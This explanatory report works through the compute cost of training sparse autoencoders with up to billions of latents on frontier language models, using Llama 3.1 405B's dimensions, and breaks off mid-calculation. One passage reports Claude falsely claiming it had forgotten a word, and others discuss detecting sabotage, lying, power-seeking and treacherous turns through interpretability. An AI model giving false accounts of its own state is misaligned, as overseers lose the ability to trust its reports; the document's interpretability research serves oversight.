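# The projected cost of billion-latent sparse autoencoders compared with frontier pretraining

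## Sparse autoencoders and the two large dictionaries of 2024

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a language model. It takes the list of numbers that the model computes at one point while processing text, and approximately reconstructs it as a sum of a few fixed directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person could name, such as a city or a bug in a program. They call the set of directions a dictionary, and also use that word for the whole autoencoder.

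The two largest dictionaries of 2024 were Anthropic's, with 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's, with 16 million for GPT-4. Neither company thought it had come close to covering its model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) said that billions or trillions of directions might be needed. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues expected that finding every direction in every layer would take much more computation than training the language model itself. Checking that expectation is mostly arithmetic, but it requires some definitions.

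### Activations, features and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, and pass it through a long stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as encoding, at any given layer, everything the model has computed about the token so far.

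Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has made public, has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 dimensions, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Each token therefore produces 126 residual-stream vectors, one per layer, or about two million numbers. These numbers are activations, which exist only while the model runs, unlike its parameters (or weights), which stay fixed once training ends. The layers compute other activations internally, but both large 2024 dictionaries were trained on the residual stream.

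The d numbers mean very little individually. They are active on every input, but a sentence involves only a tiny fraction of the concepts a model can represent. So researchers look for directions in the d-dimensional space instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, and the vector extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

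If those directions had to be exactly perpendicular, d dimensions could hold only d of them, but they can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 16,384 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√16,384, or 0.008, so a reading of one concept picks up less than one percent of the other. This interference stays small only when few concepts are active at once. With 300 active at equal strength, it adds up to noise of roughly 14% of the signal, and with 16,384 active the noise would be as large as the signal. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks use nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Templeton and colleagues find the hypothesis persuasive, though they admit that it "still isn't that tested".

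A feature here is a concept or variable that the subject model (the language model under study) itself represents. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, together with its learned direction. The literature mixes the two terms. Anthropic's paper calls its units features, while OpenAI's technical paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), calls them latents. The distinction matters financially because a lab pays to train latents in the hope that they will correspond to features.

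One latent in Anthropic's largest dictionary responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent matches something the model uses. But OpenAI reported that many of its latents activate with no clear pattern, and those take as much compute to train as the others.

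### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write x for the residual-stream vector of one token, and n for the number of latents, which is the dictionary's width. In the basic version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, the encoder turns x into n latent strengths, z, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

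W_enc has n rows of d numbers each. Multiplying one row by the vector gives the strength of one latent, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. W_dec has n columns of d numbers each, and each column is the direction that its latent contributes to the rebuilt vector. The two b terms are learned offsets that add a negligible number of parameters, so the dictionary has about 2 × n × d parameters.

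Nothing so far makes the latents sparse. With n much larger than d, an autoencoder could copy its input perfectly by using thousands of latents at once, and nobody would learn anything from the result. The older remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all latent strengths to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes every active latent, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Anthropic's version of the penalty also multiplies each strength by the length of the latent's direction. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

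The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly, an effect called shrinkage. In the simplest case, a single latent has a direction of length 1 and a correct strength of a. Training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the learned strength, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is always too weak. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) says shrinkage compromises the fidelity of the concepts that a dictionary recovers. Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage directly by freezing the choice of active latents in trained autoencoders and re-optimising only the strengths. In the L1 autoencoders, the strengths tended to increase.

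They found no such drift in autoencoders with the alternative rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets all the others to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. In OpenAI's tests, TopK also gave a lower error than the L1 version at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with width. TopK's drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or the key word of a proof. A third approach sets a threshold that a latent must exceed; *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) names JumpReLU as an example.

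A dictionary may use only a few dozen or a few hundred latents per token, but under all of these rules the encoder has to compute all n strengths to determine which ones.

### FLOP and the cost of pretraining

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Most of a language model's FLOP go to training it and running it, and this comparison concerns training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave like an assistant.

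A simple rule gives the cost of pretraining:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds 4 more. *TESSERA v2* (2026) derives these for a single layer, with 2 FLOP per parameter to compute how the error depends on the layer's inputs and 2 to compute how it depends on the parameters.

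Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the 3.8 × 10²⁵ reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) after rounding.

The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of text the model can see at once. It adds about 4% for Llama 3.1 405B at the 8,000-token length of its main pretraining stage, according to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, so it can be ignored here.

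Mixture-of-experts models need a larger adjustment because they send each token through only some of their parameters, so multiplying by the full count would overstate the compute. The standard practice, which *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) follows, is to count only the active parameters, those that a given token uses. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all its parameters are active on every token.

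### The two dictionaries

Anthropic published its paper in May 2024 but did not post it to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026. The researchers trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, all on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly to reduce cost, because it has fewer dimensions than the vectors inside the layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

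"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained its sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty and a single pass through the data. The subject model was the finished Claude that customers used, but the training text resembled part of Claude's pretraining data and included no chat transcripts. For the largest run, the paper used scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller runs, to set the length of training.

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, or fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may have failed to capture as much as a third of what was in the residual stream.

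OpenAI's paper followed in June. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through. They wanted a layer late enough to hold many features, but not so late that it would specialise in predicting the next token. They trained on activations from 40 billion tokens, which is about 305,000 steps at the batch size of 131,072 tokens used in most of their experiments. Each text snippet was 64 tokens long, which the researchers conceded might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

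OpenAI also replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI had wanted to train the dictionary until the error levelled off, as it did with its smaller dictionaries, but it stopped early because it did not have enough compute, even for one layer.

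### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. A latent that never activates contributes nothing to the rebuilt vector, so the error produces no gradient to update it. Both teams call a latent dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Width | Dead | Live latents | Latents trained per live one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | 1.0 |
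| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | 2.9 |
| GPT-4, 16M | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million | 1.1 |

The encoder multiplies the input by every row of its table, so dead latents take as much computation as live ones. Anthropic's largest run therefore computed 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live. Across its three runs, the share of dead latents rose with width. Increasing the width eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million, increased the number of live latents only about 4.3 times. If 65% of a larger dictionary also died, a billion live latents would require a width of nearly 2.9 billion.

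OpenAI's dictionary had half the width but more live latents. Gao and colleagues credit two changes. They initialized each latent's encoder row to point the same way as its decoder direction, and they added a second, small loss term. This term trains a batch of dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which can make the dead latents active again. It increases compute by about 10%. Without any such measures, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests on GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. The L1 penalty probably doesn't explain the 65% death rate, since OpenAI's own L1 baselines, which used other countermeasures, also had few dead latents. That rate seems to be a flaw of one training recipe from early 2024, so a projection for a better recipe can reasonably assume something closer to 7%.

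However, this definition can count working latents as dead if their concepts are rare enough. A latent that responds perfectly to a concept appearing once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test would misclassify almost every such latent. A dictionary with billions of latents would presumably exist to capture concepts about that rare, so the sample would have to grow along with the dictionary.

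### What the companies did not disclose

The published figures are not enough to calculate the compute used in either run. OpenAI gave the width and token budget of its dictionary, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, architecture and training compute, citing competition and safety. The dimension d of GPT-4's residual stream and both numbers in the rule for pretraining compute are therefore missing. Anthropic disclosed less. Templeton and colleagues left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and removed the units from some of their plots. They also left out the number of training steps for the 34-million run, so its token budget is unknown.

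Any projection has to use the dimensions of a model that has made them public. Llama 3.1 405B is the natural choice because Meta has published every figure the calculation needs, and Meta's tests found the model comparable to GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. Similar performance doesn't imply the same internal dimensions, however. The number of parameters in a dictionary is proportional to d, the width of the residual stream, so if GPT-4's residual stream is half as wide as Llama's, a projection based on Llama will overstate the cost of a GPT-4 dictionary by a factor of two.

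## What a billion latents means and why anyone would want them

"A billion latents" can describe projects that differ in size more than a hundredfold. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so covering its whole residual stream would take 126 dictionaries, one after each layer. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary has "16 million" latents, which presumably means 2²⁴, or 16.8 million, since researchers usually pick powers of two. At that width, the 126 dictionaries would have 2.1 billion latents in total. A single dictionary with a billion latents would have about half as many. A billion at every layer would come to about 135 billion, counting a billion as 2³⁰.

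| Meaning | Latents per layer | Total trained | Live if 7% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion shared among 126 layers | 7.9 million | 1.0 billion | 0.9 billion |
| OpenAI's width at all 126 layers | 16.8 million | 2.1 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 2³⁰ at one layer | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 2³⁰ at all 126 layers | 1.07 billion | 135 billion | 126 billion |

The last column uses the death rate of OpenAI's run. At Anthropic's 65%, only about 376 million of 2³⁰ latents would be live.

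Dividing a billion latents among 126 layers would be the least ambitious of these projects, because each layer's dictionary would be only about half as wide as the one OpenAI trained in 2024. Putting all billion at one layer would require a dictionary 32 times wider than Anthropic's largest.

### Why researchers want full coverage

Researchers can find the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude with fewer than a billion latents, but a smaller dictionary may leave out concepts that matter for safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes the long-run aim as something like a brain scan for AI models, a checkup that would probably catch a tendency to lie or to seek power. If the dictionary has no latent for some kind of sabotage, the scan will come back clean even if the model is planning it.

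A researcher looking for one particular concept can use a cheaper method, such as a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of the concept. But the researcher has to think of the concept first, and that can be hard. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they held that latent at twice its maximum value, Claude produced the word and explained that it couldn't really forget anything. They doubt they would have predicted that latent in advance.

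That latent came from their smallest dictionary, though, which has a million latents, so some of what safety researchers want is evidently available at modest widths. Other latents highlighted in the same work, including one for the production of biological weapons and one for treacherous turns, came from the 34-million-latent dictionary. The argument for going to a billion is that some important concepts are rarer still. That seems plausible, because a concept's frequency in web text has little to do with how much harm it could do. The details of one pathogen, for example, might appear in very few documents.

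### Rare concepts and wide dictionaries

A test with London boroughs gives the clearest evidence that 34 million latents were too few. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To check whether a concept had its own latent, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

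The test could miss a latent that ranked sixth, or one that Claude described badly, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Still, coverage rose with width across the three dictionaries, as expected if representing the missing boroughs takes more latents.

The researchers then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing words with few other meanings, and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. For each dictionary, there was a frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent, and it followed a simple rule:

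threshold frequency ≈ 1 / number of live latents

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. The measured thresholds were slightly lower than this rule gives, so the dictionaries did slightly better. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of live latents, the curves roughly coincided. They concluded that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Of the published arguments for the billion figure, this is the closest to a derivation.

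Even a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would come up about 15,600 times in the 15.6 trillion tokens that Llama 3.1 405B trained on. A concept at the threshold of Anthropic's largest dictionary would come up 1.3 million times in the same text. It is hard to believe that a model learns nothing from concepts that appear fewer than a million times in its training data. By the same rule, a dictionary with a trillion live latents would include concepts that appear about 16 times in Llama's training data.

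Under the same rule, a lab needs a billion latents at one layer to reach the rare concepts, so totals across layers can be misleading. If a lab trained a dictionary of OpenAI's width at all 126 layers, it would have about two billion live latents in total. But each dictionary would have only 15.6 million of them and would train on text with the same mix of common and rare concepts, so the threshold at each layer would be about once in 16 million tokens.

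The rule may not hold at a billion latents. The test covered three dictionaries with between one million and 12 million live latents, and a billion is more than 80 times the top of that range. The test also used only concepts with unambiguous one-word names, which leaves out concepts like sarcasm that can't be counted by searching for a string.

"Frequency" could also refer to how often a concept appears in the dictionary's training text or in Claude's. The researchers couldn't tell which matters because the two texts were similar. If it is the frequency in the dictionary's training text, a lab could find a rare concept by adding text about it, without widening the dictionary.

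Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary learns concepts roughly in order of how common they are, then ten times as many latents will reach concepts ten times rarer. Zipf's law would also mean sharply diminishing returns. If it held exactly for the billion most common concepts, the top 12 million would account for 79% of their occurrences, and the other 988 million would account for 21%.

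### Other guesses at the total

OpenAI didn't explain its estimate of "billions or trillions of features" or specify whether it meant one layer or the whole model. The nearest thing to support is in the technical paper, where Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models built like GPT-4 but of different sizes and found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests that frontier models need wider dictionaries than small models, but it doesn't give a total.

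Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a rough estimate of how many features there might be in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had by then found about 13 million, including features for some San Francisco neighborhoods. Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about its street intersections. Each neighborhood must have at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion. The weak point is applying that ratio to the whole dictionary, since features for place names may well multiply a hundredfold but those for the rules of Python syntax surely don't.

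Olah added that the vast majority of features might be very rare, and that researchers might never be able to resolve them without a breakthrough. He called these rare features a kind of dark matter. He thought they mattered less than common features because they occur less often.

Amodei estimated that there are "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", but gave no calculation. He contrasted this with the more than 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Sonnet figure includes dead latents, so the actual gap is wider than the one he described.

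An informal estimate from online discussion of Anthropic's paper derives the number of features in a model from the facts it has memorized. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has memorized about six billion bits of information, and each feature accounts for 12 bits. The model would then have around 500 million features. If the number of features grows in proportion to parameters, Llama 3.1 405B would have about 2.9 billion. These totals cover the whole model, and they would be higher if a feature typically accounts for fewer than 12 bits.

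The same estimate came with a doubt that sparse autoencoders would work at all when latents are active so rarely. The doubt is reasonable, since a latent learns only from the tokens on which it is active. OpenAI's run used 40 billion tokens. In a run of that length, a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have about 40 tokens to learn from.

These guesses cluster around a billion, but much of the apparent agreement comes from a single set of Claude dictionaries at one layer of one model. Amodei runs Anthropic, which trained the dictionaries, and Olah is an author of the paper about them. Adler and Shavit (2024), computer scientists at MIT and Red Hat, wrote in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, but they cite Anthropic's paper for that claim.

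### Anthropic's claim about compute

Templeton and colleagues, who expected full coverage to take "much more compute" than training the model, thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features even at the one layer they studied. Anthropic put the point about compute more strongly in its public announcement, where it called a full set of features "cost-prohibitive" and expected the computation to "vastly exceed" that of training. Anthropic published no calculation behind either statement. The claim needs five premises:

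1. The residual stream at each layer contains far more than 34 million features.
2. Each layer needs its own dictionary.
3. The cost of a dictionary grows with its width multiplied by its token budget.
4. The token budget has to grow along with the width.
5. No much cheaper method exists.

If all five hold, the compute required grows very quickly. Going from 34 million latents to 2³⁰ makes a dictionary 32 times wider. If it also needs 32 times as many tokens, training it takes 1,024 times as much compute, and training 126 such dictionaries takes 129,000 times as much. If the first run used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the full set would use more compute than pretraining.

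Anthropic's announcement limited the last premise to "our current techniques", and the paper called for much more efficient algorithms because the cost "won't be tenable" otherwise. Experiments can settle how cost and token budgets grow, but the number of features is harder to settle because it isn't clear what there is to count.

### How many features are there?

Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't have an estimate of how many features there are", and added that they wouldn't know how to tell when they had found them all, or even whether that was the right way to think about it. Two years later, the position has hardly changed. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several latents.

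Anthropic saw similar splitting in its own dictionaries. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Claude may represent eleven San Francisco concepts that the smaller dictionaries had too few latents to separate, or it may represent fewer concepts, which the largest dictionary split because it had spare latents.

As a dictionary grows, its latents may keep splitting into narrower ones without limit. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that activates one latent per token. With a latent for every possible direction, it could reconstruct every vector perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. A falling reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that new latents correspond to new features.

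Some features may also not be single directions. In Anthropic's updates, Olah discusses the possibility that a model represents the days of the week along a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday. Every point on such a curve has its own direction, so counting each direction as a feature would give infinitely many features from one curve. A dictionary could keep adding latents along the curve, each slightly different from its neighbors, until the lab's budget ran out.

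The coffee-shop argument has a different problem, which is that a model can know about a thing without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. A model might similarly represent a coffee shop as a café on a certain street in a certain neighborhood, with no feature specific to the shop. It might represent the missing boroughs this way too.

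The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest one, so splitting and combination can't explain all of the extra width. At least some of it went to concepts that the smallest dictionary had missed.

A network's parameter count also limits how many features it can have. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with a vector's dimension, which makes trillions of features conceivable, but a network has to compute its features as well as store them, and that takes parameters. Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of problems, a layer with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They conclude that a network's parameter count gives a good estimate of how many features it computes.

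The simplest of their problems shows why. A network receives m yes-or-no inputs and has to output the same m values in some arbitrary order. There are m! possible orders, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(m!) bits to pick out the right one, which is about m × (log₂ m − 1.44). If each feature of Llama 3.1 405B required wiring as arbitrary as this, its 405 billion parameters would have to supply:

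| Distinct features in the whole model | Bits needed per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | 0.08 |
| 135 billion | 12 |
| 1 trillion | 95 |

Models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and they probably can't use all 16. A billion features would fit easily, but a trillion would not. The calculation is rough, because real features surely follow patterns that take fewer bits to specify than a random order does, and the proof concerns simple logical tasks. It still makes the upper end of OpenAI's range look doubtful for a model of Llama's size.

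A layer probably contains far more than 34 million features, because a concept had to be quite common before Anthropic's dictionary had a latent for it. No one knows whether the number is 200 million or five billion.

### Does every layer need its own dictionary?

The 135 billion latents of the most expensive project would almost certainly represent fewer than 135 billion different features. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge at layer 60 is probably still there at layer 61. Two dictionaries trained one layer apart would therefore use much of their compute to learn the same features.

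Anthropic's reasons for using the residual stream support the same conclusion. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are split across several layers, a problem they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream adds the parts together, so a dictionary at one layer may be enough to recover features that earlier layers built together. It can't properly recover a feature that later layers have yet to finish. This is a reason to train dictionaries at several depths, including a late one, but it doesn't show that a lab needs one at all 126 layers. Anthropic's results all come from one layer, so we can't tell from them how much neighboring layers have in common. If one dictionary for every ten layers were enough, a lab would need only 13, and the total would fall from 135 billion latents to 14 billion.

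The count could also go up. OpenAI noted that finding features at one point in a model is only a first step, since researchers also want to know how the model computes and uses them. For that, Anthropic's researchers would like dictionaries for what happens inside the layers as well as for the residual stream between them. Each layer has two main components, an attention block and a feed-forward network. A lab that trained a billion-latent dictionary for each component and for the residual stream at every layer would have 378 dictionaries and about 406 billion latents.

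## Training compute of a dictionary compared with its subject model

The compute needed to train each of these dictionaries depends on the number of latents, the dimension d of the vectors, the token budget T, and whether the training code skips multiplications by zero. It can be calculated by hand for a model with public dimensions. For a dictionary at every layer, training compute relative to pretraining depends on two ratios: latents per dimension, and the dictionary's tokens as a share of the model's.

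### FLOP per token

A dictionary with n latents, trained on activations of dimension d, has about 2 × n × d parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training any network made of matrix multiplications takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, provided the zeros are multiplied like any other number. Dense training of a dictionary does this, so it takes about 12 × n × d FLOP per token.

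The 12nd FLOPs come from six operations that take 2nd each. Two are in the forward pass, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. The other four are in the backward pass, which computes gradients for the decoder's parameters, the latent activations, the encoder's parameters, and the offset b_pre that the encoder subtracts from its input. The offset has only d numbers, but computing its gradient requires backpropagating through the whole encoder. A dictionary without the offset would take 10nd.

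A dictionary with the 2²⁴ (16.8 million) latents OpenAI used, trained on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B, where d is 16,384, would have 550 billion parameters, more than Llama itself. Dense training of this dictionary for a single layer would take 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP per token, compared with 2.4 × 10¹² for pretraining the entire model. The dictionary's total training compute would be lower only because it would be trained on far fewer tokens. OpenAI used 40 billion, and Meta pretrained Llama on 390 times as many.

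### Sparse kernels

Most of the decoder's computation is wasted because it multiplies every column by its latent's strength, and most strengths are zero. If 300 of 16.8 million latents are active on a token, the decoder multiplies all but 300 columns by zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this waste with two custom kernels (small GPU programs). DenseSparseMatmul multiplies an ordinary matrix by a mostly empty one, using only the nonzero entries. MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two full matrices but computes the result only at chosen positions.

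In the table, k is the number of active latents per token and B is the number of tokens in a batch.

| Operation | Dense cost per token | Method | New cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | 2nd | Ordinary multiplication | 2nd |
| Decoder forward pass | 2nd | DenseSparseMatmul | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | 2nd | DenseSparseMatmul | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | 2nd | MatmulAtSparseIndices | 2kd |
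| Encoder gradient | 2nd | DenseSparseMatmul | 2kd |
| Offset (b_pre) gradient | 2nd | Sum over the batch, then multiply once | 2nd/B |

In the decoder's forward pass, the kernel adds up the columns of the k active latents. Only those columns affect the output, so only they get a gradient. The latent gradient needs a second kernel because the error vector and the decoder columns are both dense. Training needs this gradient only for the k active latents, because TopK sets the others to zero and small changes in their strengths would not affect the output. The encoder gradient is sparse for the same reason.

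The offset b_pre needs no special kernel. Every token shares it, so the code can sum the gradients over the whole batch and multiply the sum by the encoder matrix once. In a batch of 131,072 tokens, this replaces 131,072 such multiplications with one.

With 300 active latents, the four operations that now take 2kd FLOP per token come to 0.007% of the encoder's forward pass. Nearly all the remaining compute is therefore that pass, which takes 2nd FLOP per token. The reduction from 12nd to 2nd is the saving of "up to 6x" that Gao and colleagues give as the theoretical limit. The encoder's forward pass stays dense because TopK can't select the largest strengths until all of them have been computed.

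Real runs fall somewhat short of the limit. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass was "much of the compute", but not all, and their extra loss term for reviving dead latents adds about 10%. They also warn that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest widths. This slowdown is more than a factor of six, so some of it must come from engineering differences that a FLOP count leaves out.

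The best recent measurement comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of dictionary in which each latent reads from the model at one layer and helps to predict the output of the feed-forward network at that layer and every later one. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. It had 32,768 latents per layer, and 360 latents across all layers were active on each token. Sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times faster.

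Based on FLOP alone, the gain should be much larger. Each layer's latents need a separate decoder matrix for every layer they write to, so the transcoder has 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices. The decoder accounts for nearly all of the dense FLOP, and removing its share should cut the arithmetic by a factor of at least 28. The rest of the time presumably goes to tasks such as moving data between chips and updating parameters, since the optimizer can update every parameter at each step even when few latents are active.

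Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of OpenAI's kernels for dictionaries that span several layers, because of the same quadratic growth in decoder matrices. With these kernels, the FLOP count grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of with its square.

Such kernels are easier to use when the number of active latents is fixed. Zhuo and colleagues point out that their code always handles arrays of the same shape, whereas under a rule like JumpReLU the number of active latents varies, so the code has to track it. This is a practical reason to use TopK in very wide dictionaries, separate from reconstruction error.

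For a projection, 2·n·d is close to the minimum for training a standard dictionary, and 12·n·d is a fair estimate for code without special kernels. Both figures count arithmetic rather than GPU hours, so special kernels may reduce a lab's GPU bill by less than a factor of six.

### The cost ratio

The cost ratio, R, is the compute for training dictionaries at all the chosen sites divided by the pretraining compute of the subject model. Working it out requires the number of parameters in a transformer, which is roughly:

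parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d²

In the classic design, each layer has four d × d attention matrices and two d × 4d feed-forward matrices, where d is the width of the residual stream. These have 4d² and 8d² parameters, for a total of 12d² per layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the same total for these proportions. Newer models often use a gated feed-forward network, which has three matrices instead of two. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives the same factor of 12 for a gated model whose feed-forward networks are 8/3 times as wide as the residual stream, since 3 × 8/3 = 8.

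Pretraining on D tokens then takes 6 × 12 × layers × d² × D FLOP. One dictionary per layer, each trained densely on T tokens, takes layers × 12ndT. Dividing the second by the first gives:

R = (1/6) × (n/d) × (T/D) with dense training

R = (1/36) × (n/d) × (T/D) with sparse kernels

The number of layers cancels. A deeper model needs more dictionaries, but it also cost proportionally more to pretrain.

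The dense formula is easiest to read as a comparison between one dictionary and the layer that produces its input. The dictionary has 2dn parameters and the layer has 12d², so the dictionary is n/(6d) times as large. Both take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but the dictionary is trained on only T/D times as many tokens. At OpenAI's width, a dictionary on Llama is 171 times as large as its layer but is trained on only 0.26% as many tokens, so training it takes 44% as much compute as training the layer (171 × 0.26%).

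In the sparse formula, the kernels remove five sixths of the dictionary's work and none of the model's, so 1/6 becomes 1/36.

Halving the width d of the residual stream halves the FLOP for a dictionary with a given number of latents, but it quarters the parameters in each layer of the model. With the same number of layers and pretraining tokens, the dictionaries would therefore take twice as much compute relative to pretraining.

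The ratio of dictionary training tokens to pretraining tokens, T/D, has fallen. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), OpenAI trained GPT-3, its largest model of 2020, on 300 billion tokens. A dictionary trained on 40 billion tokens would use 13% as many tokens as GPT-3, but only 0.26% of Llama's 15.6 trillion. By this measure, a dictionary with a fixed width and token budget takes less compute relative to pretraining each time a lab trains a bigger model on more text. A fixed width may not be enough, however, since Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

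The factor of 12 doesn't hold for every model. It works very well for Llama 3.1 405B, where 12 × 126 × 16,384² comes to 406 billion. Other models can have much wider feed-forward networks. From the dimensions and parameter counts in *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on Google's family of open models, the factor comes out as follows, without the parameters of the vocabulary table:

| Model | Layers | d | Parameters (billions) | Parameters ÷ (layers × d²) |
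|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 8.3 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

For the 27B model, the simple formula would overstate R by a factor of more than two. It is safer to compute the dictionaries' FLOP directly and divide by the pretraining compute, using the formula mainly to see which factors determine R.

Both formulas also assume a dense subject model and one dictionary per layer. With more or fewer dictionaries, R changes roughly in proportion.

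### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024 and is no longer a leading model, but it is simple to work with. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta explains that it chose a standard dense transformer over a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

Suppose a lab trained dictionaries on Llama with OpenAI's width, 16.8 million latents, and OpenAI's token budget, 40 billion tokens. The cost at one layer would be:

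dense: 12 × 16.8 million × 16,384 × 40 billion = 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

sparse: 2 × 16.8 million × 16,384 × 40 billion = 2.2 × 10²² FLOP

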